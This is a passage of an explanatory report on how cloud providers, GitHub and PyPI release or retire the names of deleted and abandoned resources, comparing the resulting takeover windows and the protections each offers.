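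The global namespace is still the default, so customers have to opt in to the new scheme. A company can make it compulsory for its staff with a policy that refuses any request to create a bucket unless the condition key s3:x-amz-bucket-namespace has the value "account-regional". It can apply the policy to particular users or across all its accounts. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* recommends applying the policy to test accounts and new accounts first, and to live systems only after moving them, since a sudden ban could disrupt teams that still need global names.

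The new scheme costs nothing extra and is available in every AWS region except Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. But it does not protect the buckets that customers created during S3's first 20 years. AWS cannot rename them, so an owner who wants a protected name has to create a new bucket, copy the files and change every reference to the old one. The old name remains in the global namespace, so a stranger can still take it if the owner deletes the old bucket. Templates that other people have already copied will also keep producing the old kind of name.

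The two account managers suggest watching the old bucket until requests stop and then keeping it for about another 14 days. This would catch a program that runs every night but could easily miss one that runs once a quarter, or a laptop that someone turns on again after a year. They add that keeping the old bucket indefinitely, even when empty, is safest, and the nine-year-old requests for Emscripten's files support this advice.

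### When the operator stops paying

All these measures require the owner to act. A developer who has died cannot delete buckets, move them or add checks to software. The bills go unpaid, and AWS eventually closes the account.

Under the AWS Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice of a missed payment, and may end the contract if the customer has not resolved the problem within 30 days of suspension. AWS does not say how long after a missed payment it usually suspends an account.

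AWS's help pages give two different periods between an account's closure and its permanent closure. According to its advice on suspended accounts, updated in March 2026, AWS closes an account if the customer does not reinstate it within 30 days, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later. Its guide to closing an account gives 90 days instead of 60. The total from suspension is therefore either 90 or 120 days. The 60-day figure may come from counting the 90 days from suspension, but AWS does not explain the difference.

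During this time the account can still be saved, but only if someone pays the outstanding bills, and AWS asks for payment within 30 days of closure. Nobody, including AWS's support staff, can delete anything from a suspended account. Once the closure is permanent, AWS deletes the account's contents and resources, except for certain activity logs.

AWS does not say when the bucket names become available. They may be released when AWS deletes the buckets, as they are when a customer does so, but none of the periods above refers to names. The contract also does not guarantee that the files will stay in place until then. AWS promises most departing customers that it will not remove their content for 30 days, but this does not cover accounts that it terminates for non-payment.

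In *Cannot re-create S3 bucket present in a deleted account*, a question on AWS's user forum, a user reported closing an account without deleting a bucket in it. About a month later, the user still could not create a bucket with the same name in a new account, and attempts to reach the old one failed with the error "AllAccessDisabled". One person replied that the name would become free after 90 days, because until then the owner could reopen the account and would need the bucket back. Another thought it could take months or longer. Neither answer is AWS policy, and the user did not report the outcome.

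Suppose that AWS suspends the dead developer's account on 1 April 2027 and closes it on 1 May. The table compares this case with the other ways a bucket can end. For this case, the table uses the day the closure becomes permanent as the date AWS releases the bucket's name, which is a guess.

| What happens to the bucket | When a stranger can take the name | Capture window if the last reference ends on 1 December |
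|---|---|---|
| A relative deletes it on 1 March | Between 1 and 4 March | 272 to 275 days |
| AWS closes the account, permanently after 60 days | 30 June, if the guess is right | 154 days |
| AWS closes the account, permanently after 90 days | 30 July, if the guess is right | 124 days |
| Someone keeps the account open and the bucket empty | Never | Zero |
| The bucket has an account regional name | Never | Zero |

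On these assumptions, doing nothing is safer than deleting the bucket, because the unpaid account prevents anyone else from claiming the name for several months. A relative who wants to help should therefore pay the bill and empty the bucket but not delete it. If the forum user's experience is typical, the closure also gives other people some warning, because programs that rely on the bucket stop working well before a stranger can take it over, much as they do when a registrar switches off an expired domain.

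No one else can claim an account regional bucket name, even after the account is permanently closed, because AWS never reuses the account number in the name. The developer would not have had to do anything else after choosing this kind of name at the start.

The developer can also lose their domain through the same account closure if they registered it with Route 53, AWS's domain service. After closing an account, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the account's domains. Amazon is the registrar for some of these domains, and AWS deletes those 30 days later. If the account closes on 1 May, a .com domain could be deleted around 5 June and, after the usual redemption period, anyone could register it around 10 July. If the account's email address is at one of the suspended domains, that mailbox stops working too, and AWS warns that the customer then can't recover the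 account or the domain.

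## Deleted resource names at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Google releases the names of deleted buckets even faster than Amazon does. All customers of Cloud Storage, Google's counterpart to S3, share one namespace for bucket names. According to Google Cloud, a deleted bucket's name usually becomes available to anyone within seconds. If the developer's relative had deleted a Google bucket on 1 March 2027, a stranger could have claimed its name that day, and the capture window would have lasted the full 275 days until 1 December.

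An owner may be able to undo the deletion with soft delete, which keeps deleted data for a limited time. But unlike the redemption period for a .com domain, soft delete does not reserve the name. Once someone else creates a bucket with the same name, the former owner can no longer restore the old one.

If the stranger's bucket is in a different location from the old one, requests can fail for up to ten minutes after the old bucket is deleted. A program that checks for updates once a night would probably never encounter these failures.

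Google checks domain ownership for any bucket name that contains a dot, which can delay a capture. If the developer had named the bucket updates.example.com, a stranger would also have needed the domain. On the domain's usual schedule, that would have cut the window from 275 days to 195.

Google, like Amazon, advises customers who no longer need a bucket to empty it and keep it. Those who delete one should remove its name from documentation and open-source code. Amir and Mulugeta also recommend keeping an up-to-date list of deleted buckets, so that colleagues can discuss what might still depend on them.

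### Deleting a whole project

Every bucket belongs to a project, which groups a customer's resources for permissions and billing. Deleting the project also deletes its buckets, but Google may then keep their names unavailable for "weeks or longer". Google doesn't give an exact period.

According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a project stops working as soon as it is shut down, and its owners have 30 days to restore it before Google permanently deletes it. Files in Cloud Storage may disappear after seven days, so an owner who restores the project in the third week could find them missing. If the relative shut down the project on 1 March, Google would permanently delete it on 31 March. Assuming the bucket's name became free that day, the capture window would be 245 days, 30 fewer than if the relative had deleted only the bucket.

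Google is much stricter about project IDs, which it retires. Once it has fully deleted a project, nobody can use the ID again, including the former owner. A customer who wants to keep an ID for later has to leave the project open and delete only the resources inside it.

Retiring a project's ID does not protect the names of its buckets. A customer could include the ID in a bucket's name, but Google's naming rules do not reserve such names for the project, whereas S3's account regional namespace reserves names for one account. Google advises against putting project names or numbers in bucket names because anyone can test whether a bucket with a particular name exists.

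### Unpaid bills and missing owners

If the developer dies and the payments stop, Google can suspend the billing account and all the resources attached to it. Google Cloud warns that some resources may disappear for good if a billing account stays invalid for "a protracted period". Neither this warning nor the similar one in its advice on restarting services gives a number of days, whereas AWS publishes a timetable for closing suspended accounts. Google also doesn't say when the name of a bucket lost this way becomes available, so outsiders cannot work out a release date.

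Google marks a project for deletion once it has been suspended for nine months. Google describes this limit when discussing breaches of its terms, and it is unclear whether the limit also applies when the only problem is an unpaid bill.

Closing the developer's Google account deletes every project that belongs solely to that person and to no organisation, according to Google Cloud guidance last updated in May 2024. There may be a recovery period of up to 30 days first. A relative who closes what looks like an unused email account could therefore release the name of a bucket that thousands of programs still contact.

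Google's rules for "orphaned" projects, meaning those without an owner, are more lenient. Google marks an orphaned project for deletion immediately unless it meets one of several conditions, such as having a link to a billing account or logged activity from programs calling Google's services. An AI agent that makes such calls could keep its own project from being deleted after the last owner's account is gone.

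Someone else can also ask Google's support staff for access to a project that belongs to no organisation and whose owners do not respond. The staff write to all the registered owners and wait for up to a week. If nobody replies, the person asking must supply evidence of ownership, and the staff decide whether to grant access, a decision that an owner who has died cannot object to. This evidence may include control of the domain that the owners' accounts belong to, which a stranger could have bought after it lapsed. Google may also ask for billing details, the project's creation date and other facts that a stranger would find harder to provide.

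### Azure's reservations

Microsoft Azure reserves many resource names after deletion. Its App Service, which runs websites and other web applications, gives an application called test the hostname test.azurewebsites.net. If the owner deletes the application, Azure reserves the hostname for the owner's tenant, which is an organisation's directory of users and permissions. A tenant can contain several subscriptions, each with its own resources and bill. In an example from Microsoft, tenant AB contains only subscriptions A and B. If A deletes test, either A or B can immediately reuse the hostname for a new application, but no other subscription can.

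Microsoft started introducing these reservations on 14 November 2022, and customers do not have to turn them on. Schackow (2022), in *Name Reservation on App Service for Web Apps and App Service Environment*, announced a "lengthy" cooldown, after which any subscription can take the name. Under Microsoft's current App Service guidance, the former owner has "some time" to remove references or reclaim the hostname, but neither source specifies how long.

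Microsoft applies the same kind of cooldown to Azure Container Registry, which stores container images (ready-to-run software packages). After someone deletes a registry such as abc123.azurecr.io, only subscriptions in the same tenant can reuse the name until the cooldown ends. Microsoft does not state how long this cooldown lasts either.

Microsoft once published a reservation period for at least one Azure service. HolyBugx's *Reserved DNS time (Grace period) for different Azure Services* quotes Microsoft's documentation as giving a seven-day reservation for "classic" cloud services, an older Azure product. The same passage now refers to "Azure DNS policies" and omits the number.

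### How long the cooldown lasts

Microsoft's employees and moderators have given customers conflicting figures on the company's forum for how long a deleted name stays unavailable. In *How to permanently delete/purge app service in Azure?*, Mendlen (2023) asked why a name was still unavailable eight days after deletion. An employee answered that the cooldown depends on the former owner's subscription, and is around 180 days for enterprise customers and those who buy through Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider programme, and around seven days for others.

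A few months later, Marco S. Junior (2023) received a different answer, a minimum of 30 days. HolyBugx was told a fixed 30 days for App Service, seven days for virtual machines and about two hours for Traffic Manager, which distributes requests among servers. The latest reply, to Shreeraksha G (2026) in *Help Required with App service create*, gave a period of up to about 30 days.

The 30-day figure may come from a different rule. Customers can restore a deleted App Service application for 30 days, and the 2026 reply equates this recovery period with the reservation. The two periods have not always been the same, at least for storage accounts. A storage account holds a customer's files and has a hostname such as test.blob.core.windows.net. Its owner can recover it for 14 days after deletion. In *Storage account/API management deletion issue*, Russell (2023) reported deleting one on 9 June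 and still being unable to reuse its name in another subscription on 26 June, three days after the recovery period should have ended. A moderator explained that the name had a separate cooldown of 180 days for enterprise customers and seven days, or sometimes 30, for everyone else.

In February 2026 a moderator told Kawamura (2026) that a deleted storage account's name becomes available to every Azure customer after 14 days. Russell's experience contradicts this, unless Microsoft changed the rule in between. Because these accounts disagree, an owner without an enterprise subscription should not count on more than seven days for either service.

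The cooldown also causes trouble for owners who want to move to another tenant. In the comments on Schackow's announcement, one customer who needed to move about 20 applications complained that the applications could not keep their names. Others asked for a way to release a name early or to transfer its reservation to a chosen subscription. A transfer would be safer than an early release because the name would never be open to strangers. Microsoft replied that the cooldown could not be changed, although staff on the forum have offered to help in urgent cases, or when a customer can prove that both subscriptions have the same owner.

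### Old references to Azure names

A company that uses Azure App Service often wants visitors to see its own domain, so it creates a DNS record pointing to the application's Azure hostname. In Microsoft's example, the record points greatapp.contoso.com to app-contogreat-dev-001.azurewebsites.net. If the company deletes the application but leaves the record in place, a stranger who registers the Azure hostname can receive visitors to greatapp.contoso.com and get a valid certificate for that address, even though the company still owns its domain.

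App Service can prevent this if the company adds a second DNS record containing its verification ID. No other subscription can then attach greatapp.contoso.com to an application. The record does not protect programs that contact the azurewebsites.net hostname directly. For a few other services, Azure DNS offers alias records, which become empty when the owner deletes the resource they point to, leaving no capture window.

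References in code can remain after a cloud resource is deleted. TrendAI's *It's By Design* describes a search of Microsoft's public code, container images and npm packages between January and April 2024, which found references to more than 8,000 Azure resources that no longer existed and that any customer could have created again. One container image listed vstscli.azurewebsites.net as an extra source of Python packages. Microsoft had removed a build file with that address from GitHub in January 2019, but the image was still available five years later.

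The researchers also registered a storage account called accountname, a placeholder that appears in many tutorials. In four weeks it received about 54,000 requests from 2,176 IP addresses. Most were attempts to guess the names of folders and files, so the total is a poor measure of how many programs relied on the account. However, more than 1,000 requests for Word documents, which TrendAI could not explain, came from Microsoft's own network and carried access tokens.

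Microsoft moved the installer for its Azure command-line tool to a new address in April 2024 and gave up the old one. On 30 April, a bot still submitted the old address to the public catalogue used by WinGet, a Windows tool for installing software. A second bot rejected the submission because the address did not work. It would not have had this reason to reject the submission if a stranger had already registered the address and put a file there.

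Microsoft took over the resources that TrendAI reported and replaced many of the references. It also barred customers from creating resources with those names, because copies of the code elsewhere might still contain them. By contrast, the name of an ordinary customer's deleted application is reserved only until the cooldown ends.

### Hostnames that include a hash

Customers can get permanent protection for a new App Service application by choosing what Microsoft calls a secure unique default hostname. Its format is:

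```
AppName-Hash.Region.azurewebsites.net

contoso-a6gqaeashthkhkeu.eastus-01.azurewebsites.net
```

The hash is a string of 16 characters that Azure generates. The customer chooses a scope, which determines who will get the same hash when creating another application with the same name:

| Scope | Who gets the same hash for the same application name |
|---|---|
| Tenant Reuse | Anyone in the tenant, in any of its subscriptions |
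| Subscription Reuse | Anyone in the same subscription |
| Resource Group Reuse | Anyone in the same resource group, a set of resources within a subscription |
| No Reuse | Nobody, because every new application gets a new hash |

With any of the first three settings, the hostname is an owner-bound name. In *Public Preview*, Lin (2024) gives the example of a team that tests an application in one subscription, then deletes it and recreates it in another. If both subscriptions are in the same tenant and the team chooses Tenant Reuse, the application keeps its hash, and nobody outside the tenant can take the hostname during the move. No Reuse is closer to retirement, because even the former owner gets a different hash next time.

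With Tenant Reuse, the owner may still be unable to recover a deleted hostname. Azure allows only one application called test in each region, whatever its hash. A stranger who creates one after the owner deletes theirs gets a different hostname and receives none of the old requests, but prevents the owner from creating test there again. The number after the region may also change for new applications, so a replacement could be at eastus-02 instead of eastus-01. A program that still uses the old hostname would then fail to connect, but it wouldn't be exposed to a stranger.

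Microsoft launched these hostnames as a preview on 30 May 2024. In *Secure Unique Default Hostnames*, Lin (2024) announced general availability for web apps on 18 November 2024. In *Secure Unique Default Hostnames Now GA for Functions and Logic Apps*, Lin (2026) announced on 12 January 2026 that it extended to two App Service products for running small programs and automated workflows. Customers still have to opt in. The preview announcement gives Tenant Reuse as the scope for those who do so in Azure's web portal. Those who use the command line or a template can choose any of the four scopes.

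Existing applications cannot adopt the new format, because customers can select it only when creating an application. The owner can clone an old application, or restore a backup of it, into a new one with a hashed hostname. But references to the old address remain until someone changes them, as with a move to S3's account regional names.

Azure offers the same four scopes for the DNS names of public IP addresses, which customers attach to virtual machines and other resources. *Improve DNS security by using Domain Name Label Scope* (Lehr, 2024) describes two customers who use the same template with the name "contoso". One receives contoso.fjdng2acavhkevd8.westus.cloudapp.azure.com, and the other receives a name with a different hash after "contoso", even if the first customer has already deleted its resource.

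### The same test at three providers

A stranger who claims a bucket's name can also receive data that the former owner's systems send there. *The Global Namespace Risk*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes tests of this at Google Cloud, AWS and Azure. In each, the researchers set up a service that automatically saved data to a bucket or storage account. They then deleted this destination, created another with the same name elsewhere, and watched where new data went.

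| Provider | Services that kept sending data | Where the new destination was |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Cloud Logging, Pub/Sub, Storage Transfer Service | A separate project standing in for an attacker's |
| AWS | S3 replication, Amazon Data Firehose | An external account |
| Azure | Azure Monitor | Another subscription in the same tenant |

The Google services handled system logs, messages between programs and scheduled file transfers. At AWS, the researchers used a feature that copies new files from one bucket to another and a service that delivers continuous streams of data. All five began writing to the new bucket without any change to their settings. Someone checking the log settings at Google would have seen nothing wrong, because the bucket's name was still correct.

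Azure prevented other tenants from reusing the deleted storage account's name for several days, so Unit 42 could redirect the data only to another subscription in the same tenant. The reservation imposed this limit, because Azure Monitor, like the other services, did not check that it was sending data to the original account. Its settings contained the account's full resource ID, including the original subscription, but it looked up the account by its DNS name when sending data. Unit 42 did not report testing from another tenant after the reservation ended.

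The experiments assumed an intruder who already had permission to delete the victim's storage, which is not quite the same as abandonment. The security problem is still serious, because an account that could only manage storage was able to redirect logs that it had no permission to redirect. Unit 42 also describes a case in which the owner deletes the bucket but forgets the service that writes to it, and a stranger claims the name. The researchers did not demonstrate this case, but it depends on the same behaviour. They had not seen either method used in a real attack.

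Google has since changed Cloud Logging so that, from 22 June 2026, it stops sending logs to a bucket if the bucket's parent project changes, according to Google Cloud's *Logging release notes*. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot routing and storing logs* explains that Google then marks the setting that routes the logs as faulty, with the error code bucket_changed_parent_project, and emails the project's technical contacts, or its owners if there are none. To resume delivery, the customer has to recreate the setting or move the bucket back to its original project.

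This check resembles S3's bucket owner condition, but customers don't have to add anything to their requests. It also works when nobody reads the emails, because the logs stop before anyone responds. The announced change covers only logs. Unit 42 writes more generally that Google has adjusted how such services interact with storage, so it is unclear whether Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service now make the same check.

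Microsoft responded by referring customers to its existing advice on forgotten DNS records. For AWS, Unit 42 recommends the account regional namespace. Customers of AWS and Google can also set rules that block their systems from sending data to buckets outside the organisation. These rules would remain in force after the person who wrote them left, although Unit 42 notes that the AWS version has some limitations.

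### Temporary and permanent protection

Suppose the developer's update server ran on App Service and a relative deleted it on 1 March 2027. The capture window would depend on which of the forum's figures applied, or on whether the developer had chosen a hashed hostname:

| Protection | When a stranger can take the hostname | Capture window if the last reference ends on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cooldown of 7 days | 8 March | 268 days |
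| Cooldown of 30 days | 31 March | 245 days |
| Cooldown of 180 days | 28 August | 95 days |
| Hashed hostname | Never | Zero |

If the answer Mendlen received still holds, a developer working alone probably gets the seven-day cooldown and a large company the 180-day one. For abandoned software, the lone developer should get the longer cooldown, because a large company usually has staff who can find old references after a deletion, and nobody does this for a lone developer who has died.

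The cooldown has the advantage of applying automatically, even if the owner has never thought about the risk. It also lets an honest successor in another tenant eventually take over the hostname, but Azure does not check whether the next customer to request the name is a successor or an attacker. A hashed hostname blocks both, so a successor would need access to the original tenant or would have to persuade users to switch to a new address.

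The owner of an older application can move it to a hashed hostname. As with an old bucket, the owner should keep the original while anything might still refer to it, because the cooldown starts only when the original is deleted.

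## Retired repository names at GitHub

GitHub permanently retires the names of some abandoned repositories and lets strangers reuse others. Whether it retires a name depends mainly on how often people downloaded the repository in a single week.

A repository holds a project's code and its change history, which developers manage with a program called Git. Its name combines the owner's account name with the project's name. If the developer in the earlier examples has an account called exampledev and a project called updater, the repository is exampledev/updater and its address is github.com/exampledev/updater. Build scripts use this address to clone (download a full copy of) the repository, and programs in the Go language can import code directly from that address. Jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automatically building and testing software, use the same two-part names to find the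 ready-made steps, called actions, that they run.

### How a redirect hides a change of owner

Since May 2013, GitHub has redirected requests from a repository's old address to its new one when an owner renames the repository, renames the account or transfers the repository to another account (GitHub, *Repository redirects are here*, 2013). The redirect works for Git as well as for web browsers. If the account exampledev becomes example-labs, a script that clones exampledev/updater every night receives the files from example-labs/updater and reports no error.

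After the change, a stranger can register exampledev as a new account. The redirect continues to work for the script until the stranger also creates a repository called updater. The redirect then stops, and the next night the script clones the stranger's code. Each redirect from the developer's other old repositories keeps working until the stranger creates a repository with that name too.

*Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) points out that an expired domain causes an outage that warns users, but a renamed account gives them no such warning because the old address works until a stranger takes it over.

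GitHub usually redirects requests for a renamed repository, but it does not redirect calls to an action in one, according to its *Renaming a repository* page. Any job that uses the action by its old name fails with a "repository not found" error, which gives the job's maintainer a reason to correct the name.

### From the 2018 rule to the current one

In February 2018, the developer of go-bindata, a popular tool for embedding data files in Go programs, deleted his GitHub account and personal domain, and other people's builds broke. Donat Studios' *GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse* describes how some of the tool's users registered the old account name, recreated the repository from a copy and announced what they had done. They meant well, but a malicious stranger could have done the same without announcing it.

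GitHub introduced its retirement rule that April. According to *New tools for open source maintainers*, GitHub would retire the name of any open-source project with more than 100 clones in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. The rule retires the combination of owner and repository name but not the account name, so a stranger could still register exampledev and would only be prevented from creating a repository called updater there.

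GitHub has since added other grounds for retirement. GitHub's *Username reference* lists the current conditions for renamed accounts, and GitHub's *Personal account reference* applies the same conditions to deleted ones:

| What the account contains | When GitHub permanently retires the name |
|---|---|
| A public repository | It had more than 100 clones in the week before the change |
| A public repository | It had more than 100 uses of GitHub Actions in that week |
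| A public repository with an action listed on GitHub Marketplace | Always, however little people use it |
| A public container image | It has had more than 5,000 downloads |

GitHub does not define a "use" of GitHub Actions, but the term probably means a job running an action from the repository. GitHub Marketplace is GitHub's public catalogue of actions and other tools.

The conditions apply to repositories that are in the account when the owner renames or deletes the account, so deleting a repository first can prevent its name from being retired. Suppose a relative deletes the developer's updater repository in February and the account in March. Nobody can clone the repository in the week before the account is deleted, so on GitHub's wording its name would not qualify for retirement, even if the repository had thousands of clones in January.

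The container rule doesn't specify a time period, so it appears to count all downloads since publication. If 14 machines each download an image every night, they pass 5,000 downloads within a year. If they each clone a repository every night instead, they make 98 clones a week and never reach the threshold for repositories.

GitHub has had trouble enforcing the retirement of repository names. *GitHub flaw could have allowed attackers to takeover repositories of other users* (Paganini, 2022) gives a timeline of research by the security firm Checkmarx. Checkmarx reported a way around the rule in November 2021. GitHub announced a fix in March 2022, but Checkmarx found in May that the method still worked. Someone used it against open-source packages that month, and GitHub then blocked it. Checkmarx reported another method in June, which GitHub blocked in September. Researchers found more ways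 around the rule in 2023, and GitHub blocked those too.

### What counts as a clone

A program that clones a repository once a day makes 7 clones a week, and one that clones it every hour makes 168. A program has to clone the repository about every 100 minutes to pass the threshold on its own.

| Use of the repository | Clones per week | Retired on this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of programs that cloned it long ago and now only fetch changes | 0 | No |
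| One program that clones it every day | 7 | No |
| One program that clones it every two hours | 84 | No |
| 14 programs that clone it every day | 98 | No |
| 15 programs that clone it every day | 105 | Yes |
| One program that clones it every hour | 168 | Yes |

A program that already has a copy of a repository can "fetch" the changes made since its last update. The command git pull fetches those changes and merges them into the copy. *Viewing traffic to a repository* explains that GitHub's traffic figures include full clones but not fetches. GitHub does not confirm that the retirement rule uses the same figures, but the rule mentions only clones, so fetches and pulls probably do not count.

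Counting clones gives less protection to repositories whose users avoid unnecessary cloning. Autodesk, the design software company, advises anyone who already has a copy of a repository to fetch changes, because cloning transfers the entire history again, and says that a high number of clones usually indicates a badly configured build system. A repository with a hundred users whose systems are well configured may therefore lose its name to a stranger, while a single build server can protect another repository's name by cloning it every hour.

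GitHub shows the number of times a repository was cloned in the past 14 days only to people with permission to change the repository. An owner can check this number before renaming an account, but a company that relies on someone else's repository cannot tell whether GitHub would retire the repository's name.

The threshold also doesn't depend on what people use the code for. If ten hospital servers clone a repository every night to update the software that handles patient records, they make 70 clones a week. GitHub would let a stranger claim the name, even though a malicious update could do more harm there than in a game with 200 clones a week. A repository used by a single AI agent is even less likely to reach the threshold.

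GitHub's published conditions cover only the week before a rename, so later traffic does not protect the old name. For example, a developer might rename an account while a project has 20 clones a week, which is below the threshold, and an old tutorial with the original address might later become popular.

### Which names strangers can really take

Aqua Security (2023) produced the best-known early estimate. It examined a sample of more than a million repositories and found that almost 3%, or more than 36,000, were open to takeover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Millions of GitHub projects found vulnerable to exploit* (2023). The "millions" in the headline comes from applying that share to all of GitHub. Aqua drew its sample from activity logs for June 2019, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Google and Lyft owned some of the affected repositories but told Aqua that these repositories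 were no longer in use.

Researchers can overestimate the risk if they check only whether an account name is free. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* used this method for its figures on MCP servers. It did not test whether GitHub had retired the repository names, and some of the deleted accounts' names may still have been unavailable for registration. Renamed accounts are still a concern because, in 139 cases, a registry listed a server of the same name under both the old and new accounts, so a user could easily choose the old entry.

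*Context Matters* used a better test to look for agent skills that strangers could take over. The researchers registered the abandoned account names by hand and typed each old repository name into GitHub's form without creating the repository, which left the redirects in place. GitHub's response showed whether the name was retired. They then kept the accounts so that nobody else could take them.

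One of the seven repositories that failed the test had 159 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Among the exposed skills listed on the marketplace Skills.sh, the most popular had 2,032 downloads and the median was 25. Download counts are running totals, so a skill can have thousands of downloads without its repository reaching 100 clones in the week GitHub checks. Skills.sh fetches the files directly from GitHub, and the researchers recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies instead.

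### Deleted and dormant accounts

GitHub reserves a deleted username for 90 days, during which the account's repositories are gone and requests for them fail. GitHub lists no such waiting period for the old name of a renamed account, and *A First Look* treats that name as available immediately.

Suppose the developer's programs still clone exampledev/updater until 1 December 2027, but too rarely for GitHub to retire the name:

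| What happens on 1 March 2027 | When a stranger can take the repository name | Warning beforehand | Capture window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative deletes the account | 30 May | 90 days of failed requests | 185 days |
| A relative renames the account | 1 March | None | 275 days |
| Nobody touches the account | Never, while GitHub keeps the account | None needed | Zero |

Leaving the account alone is safest because GitHub does not reassign usernames that look unused. GitHub explains that much activity is private, so an account with no visible activity may still be in use. It used to consider requests for dormant names, but by September 2021 its support page stated that it no longer did. The exception is that GitHub may, at its discretion, transfer a username after a valid trademark complaint.

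An intruder could still take over a dead developer's account through a contact email address at an expired domain. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, should make this harder.

Aqua advises organisations that change their name to keep the old username as a placeholder. This stops anyone else from claiming it, but may conflict with GitHub's ban on holding account names inactively for future use. GitHub may remove or rename accounts without notice if they break this rule. An owner who keeps a placeholder would do well to publish something in it, such as a page that links to the project's new location.

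### Why GitHub does not retire every name

GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained*, published in 2024, defends the threshold as a compromise between usability and security. Retiring a name can inconvenience users, so GitHub wants a security reason before doing it. It argues that an attack on a project below the threshold is unlikely to have much impact, because few people use the project. Most developers also get other people's code through package registries such as npm and PyPI, where control of a GitHub address is normally not enough to publish a new version.

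GitHub acknowledges one exception. In May 2022, a security researcher took over the GitHub address hautelook/phpass. Packagist, a registry for the PHP language, automatically copied new releases from GitHub, so the researcher's code reached Packagist's users. Packagist has since stopped code from reaching users this way.

A problem at npm, which GitHub owns, weakened the argument further in 2026. npm's "trusted publishing" lets a job on GitHub Actions release a package without a stored password. The job presents a short-lived token containing the repository's name and a permanent number that GitHub assigned to the repository. In its 2024 post, GitHub cited this number as a reason why such tokens prevent repository takeovers. But the security firm Bloom Security found that npm checked only the name until the first successful release, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After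 Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports. If a maintainer had set up trusted publishing, never used it and then renamed the account, a stranger who recreated the repository under the old name could publish a new version of the package.

Antipov (2026), in *1500 npm-пакетов можно было угнать, просто заняв старое имя на GitHub*, puts the combined downloads of the roughly 1,500 exposed packages at more than a million a month. Bloom showed that the method works by using it on its own package, and nobody has confirmed a real attack. The case still shows a problem with the clone threshold. People who install a package from npm do not clone its repository, so someone who claims a repository name with almost no clones could control software that many people install.

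Donat had called for GitHub to retire every deleted username, and described the 2018 rule as "a decent half step". One commenter on his post compared usernames to domains and feared that all the good ones would end up taken but unused. Others argued that GitHub only hosts code, and that package managers should verify signatures. Donat replied that people do use GitHub to distribute packages, whether or not they should, and that GitHub could fix the problem most easily.

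GitHub can keep good usernames available by retiring only the combination of owner and repository. Someone who registers exampledev could then use it for anything except a project called updater, which few honest newcomers would need. Retirement would mainly hurt owners who want to return to an old name and volunteers who want to rescue a project. If GitHub had retired every abandoned combination, go-bindata's users could not have repaired everyone's builds by recreating it at the old address.

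GitHub could reduce this drawback by letting only the former owner reuse a name, as Amazon does with account regional bucket names. It already gives every account a permanent number, so it could recognise an owner who returns with the same account. People who take over an abandoned project would still have to publish it elsewhere and ask users to change their references.

GitHub already retires names after a single use on GHE.com, a separate version of GitHub for companies that need control over where their data is stored. A job on GHE.com looks for an action inside the company first and then on the public site, so an employee could replace a public action by creating an internal one with the same name. To prevent this, GitHub retires the name inside the company once anyone there has used the public action, according to GitHub's *Making retired namespaces available on GHE.com*.

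The company's administrators can reverse the retirement, but they have to create the internal repository before a job calls the public action, or GitHub will retire the name again. On the public site, GitHub's staff would have to decide who deserved an exception, which would be much more work with millions of users. This is a fair reason not to copy the GHE.com system exactly, but it does not justify leaving little-used names open to everyone.

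### Checking more than the name

People who depend on a repository can protect themselves without waiting for GitHub to change its rule. Git identifies each saved version of a project, or commit, by a hash calculated from its contents and history. A GitHub Actions job can request a version by a label such as v1.0.1 or by its commit ID:

```
uses: actions/javascript-action@v1.0.1
uses: actions/javascript-action@4be183afbd08ddadedcf09f17e8e112326894107
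```

A stranger who takes over the repository's name can attach the label v1.0.1 to malicious code, but producing different code with the same commit ID is extremely difficult. A request for the original commit ID fails if the stranger's repository lacks that commit, and returns the original code if the stranger has copied the project's history. Go programs can get similar protection by recording hashes of their dependencies in a file called go.sum.

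A program fixed to a commit stays on one version until someone chooses another. This would protect an abandoned agent from a stranger's update, but the agent would also miss genuine security fixes.

A program that needs updates from a GitHub repository can check the repository's permanent numeric ID, which GitHub's API provides. The ID stays the same after a rename, but a repository that a stranger recreates under the old name gets a new one. This check is similar to S3's bucket owner condition, and someone has to add either one while the software is still maintained.

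On 2 October 2026, GitHub introduced a fix for npm that builds this check into the registry. A new trusted publishing arrangement expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to release a version. The first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent number, so a stranger who later takes the repository's old name cannot use the arrangement to publish.

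## Abandoned and deleted package names at PyPI

The Python Package Index (PyPI), run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation, is the main public registry of software for the Python programming language. It holds more than 800,000 projects, according to piwheels' *Removing never-accessed files* (2026). Developers upload packages, and anyone can install one by name with a tool such as pip. Unlike a GitHub address, a package name does not include the owner's account name. Only one project can be called example-updater, and the command to install it stays the same if the project changes hands.

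Anyone can register a PyPI project's name immediately after its owner deletes the project. If the owner abandons the project without deleting it, nobody else can take over the name unless PyPI approves a request, which it does only on strict conditions.

### When a project counts as abandoned

The conditions come from *PEP 541*, a Python Enhancement Proposal by Langa (2017). PyPI's administrators had previously settled disputes over names without written rules, which Langa argued could make their decisions seem arbitrary. The foundation's Packaging Workgroup voted to adopt the policy in March 2018. In a reply to the announcement, also titled *PEP 541*, Python's creator van Rossum (2018) recalled that the type-checking tool mypy had taken over its PyPI name from an old, inactive project whose owner did not answer emails.

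The policy now appears on PyPI's website as PyPI's *Name Retention*. A project is abandoned only if all of these are true:

- The administrators cannot reach the owner.
- The project has had no release in the past twelve months.
- The owner has shown no activity on the project's home page, or the project lists no home page.

The administrators must try to reach the owner at least three times, and they stop trying after six weeks. They use the email address on the owner's account, the one in the package's "Author" field, and any they find in the documentation or on the home page.

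An owner who replies can keep the name, however neglected the project is. Kambiz asked in *How can we petition for removal of a defunct/unmaintained project in pypi?* about the name badfish, which belonged to a project that had not changed in nine years. Other users pointed out that a project counted as active if its owner could be reached. The owner was happy to give up the name, and could do so without PyPI's help by adding the new developers as owners.

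### Conditions for a transfer

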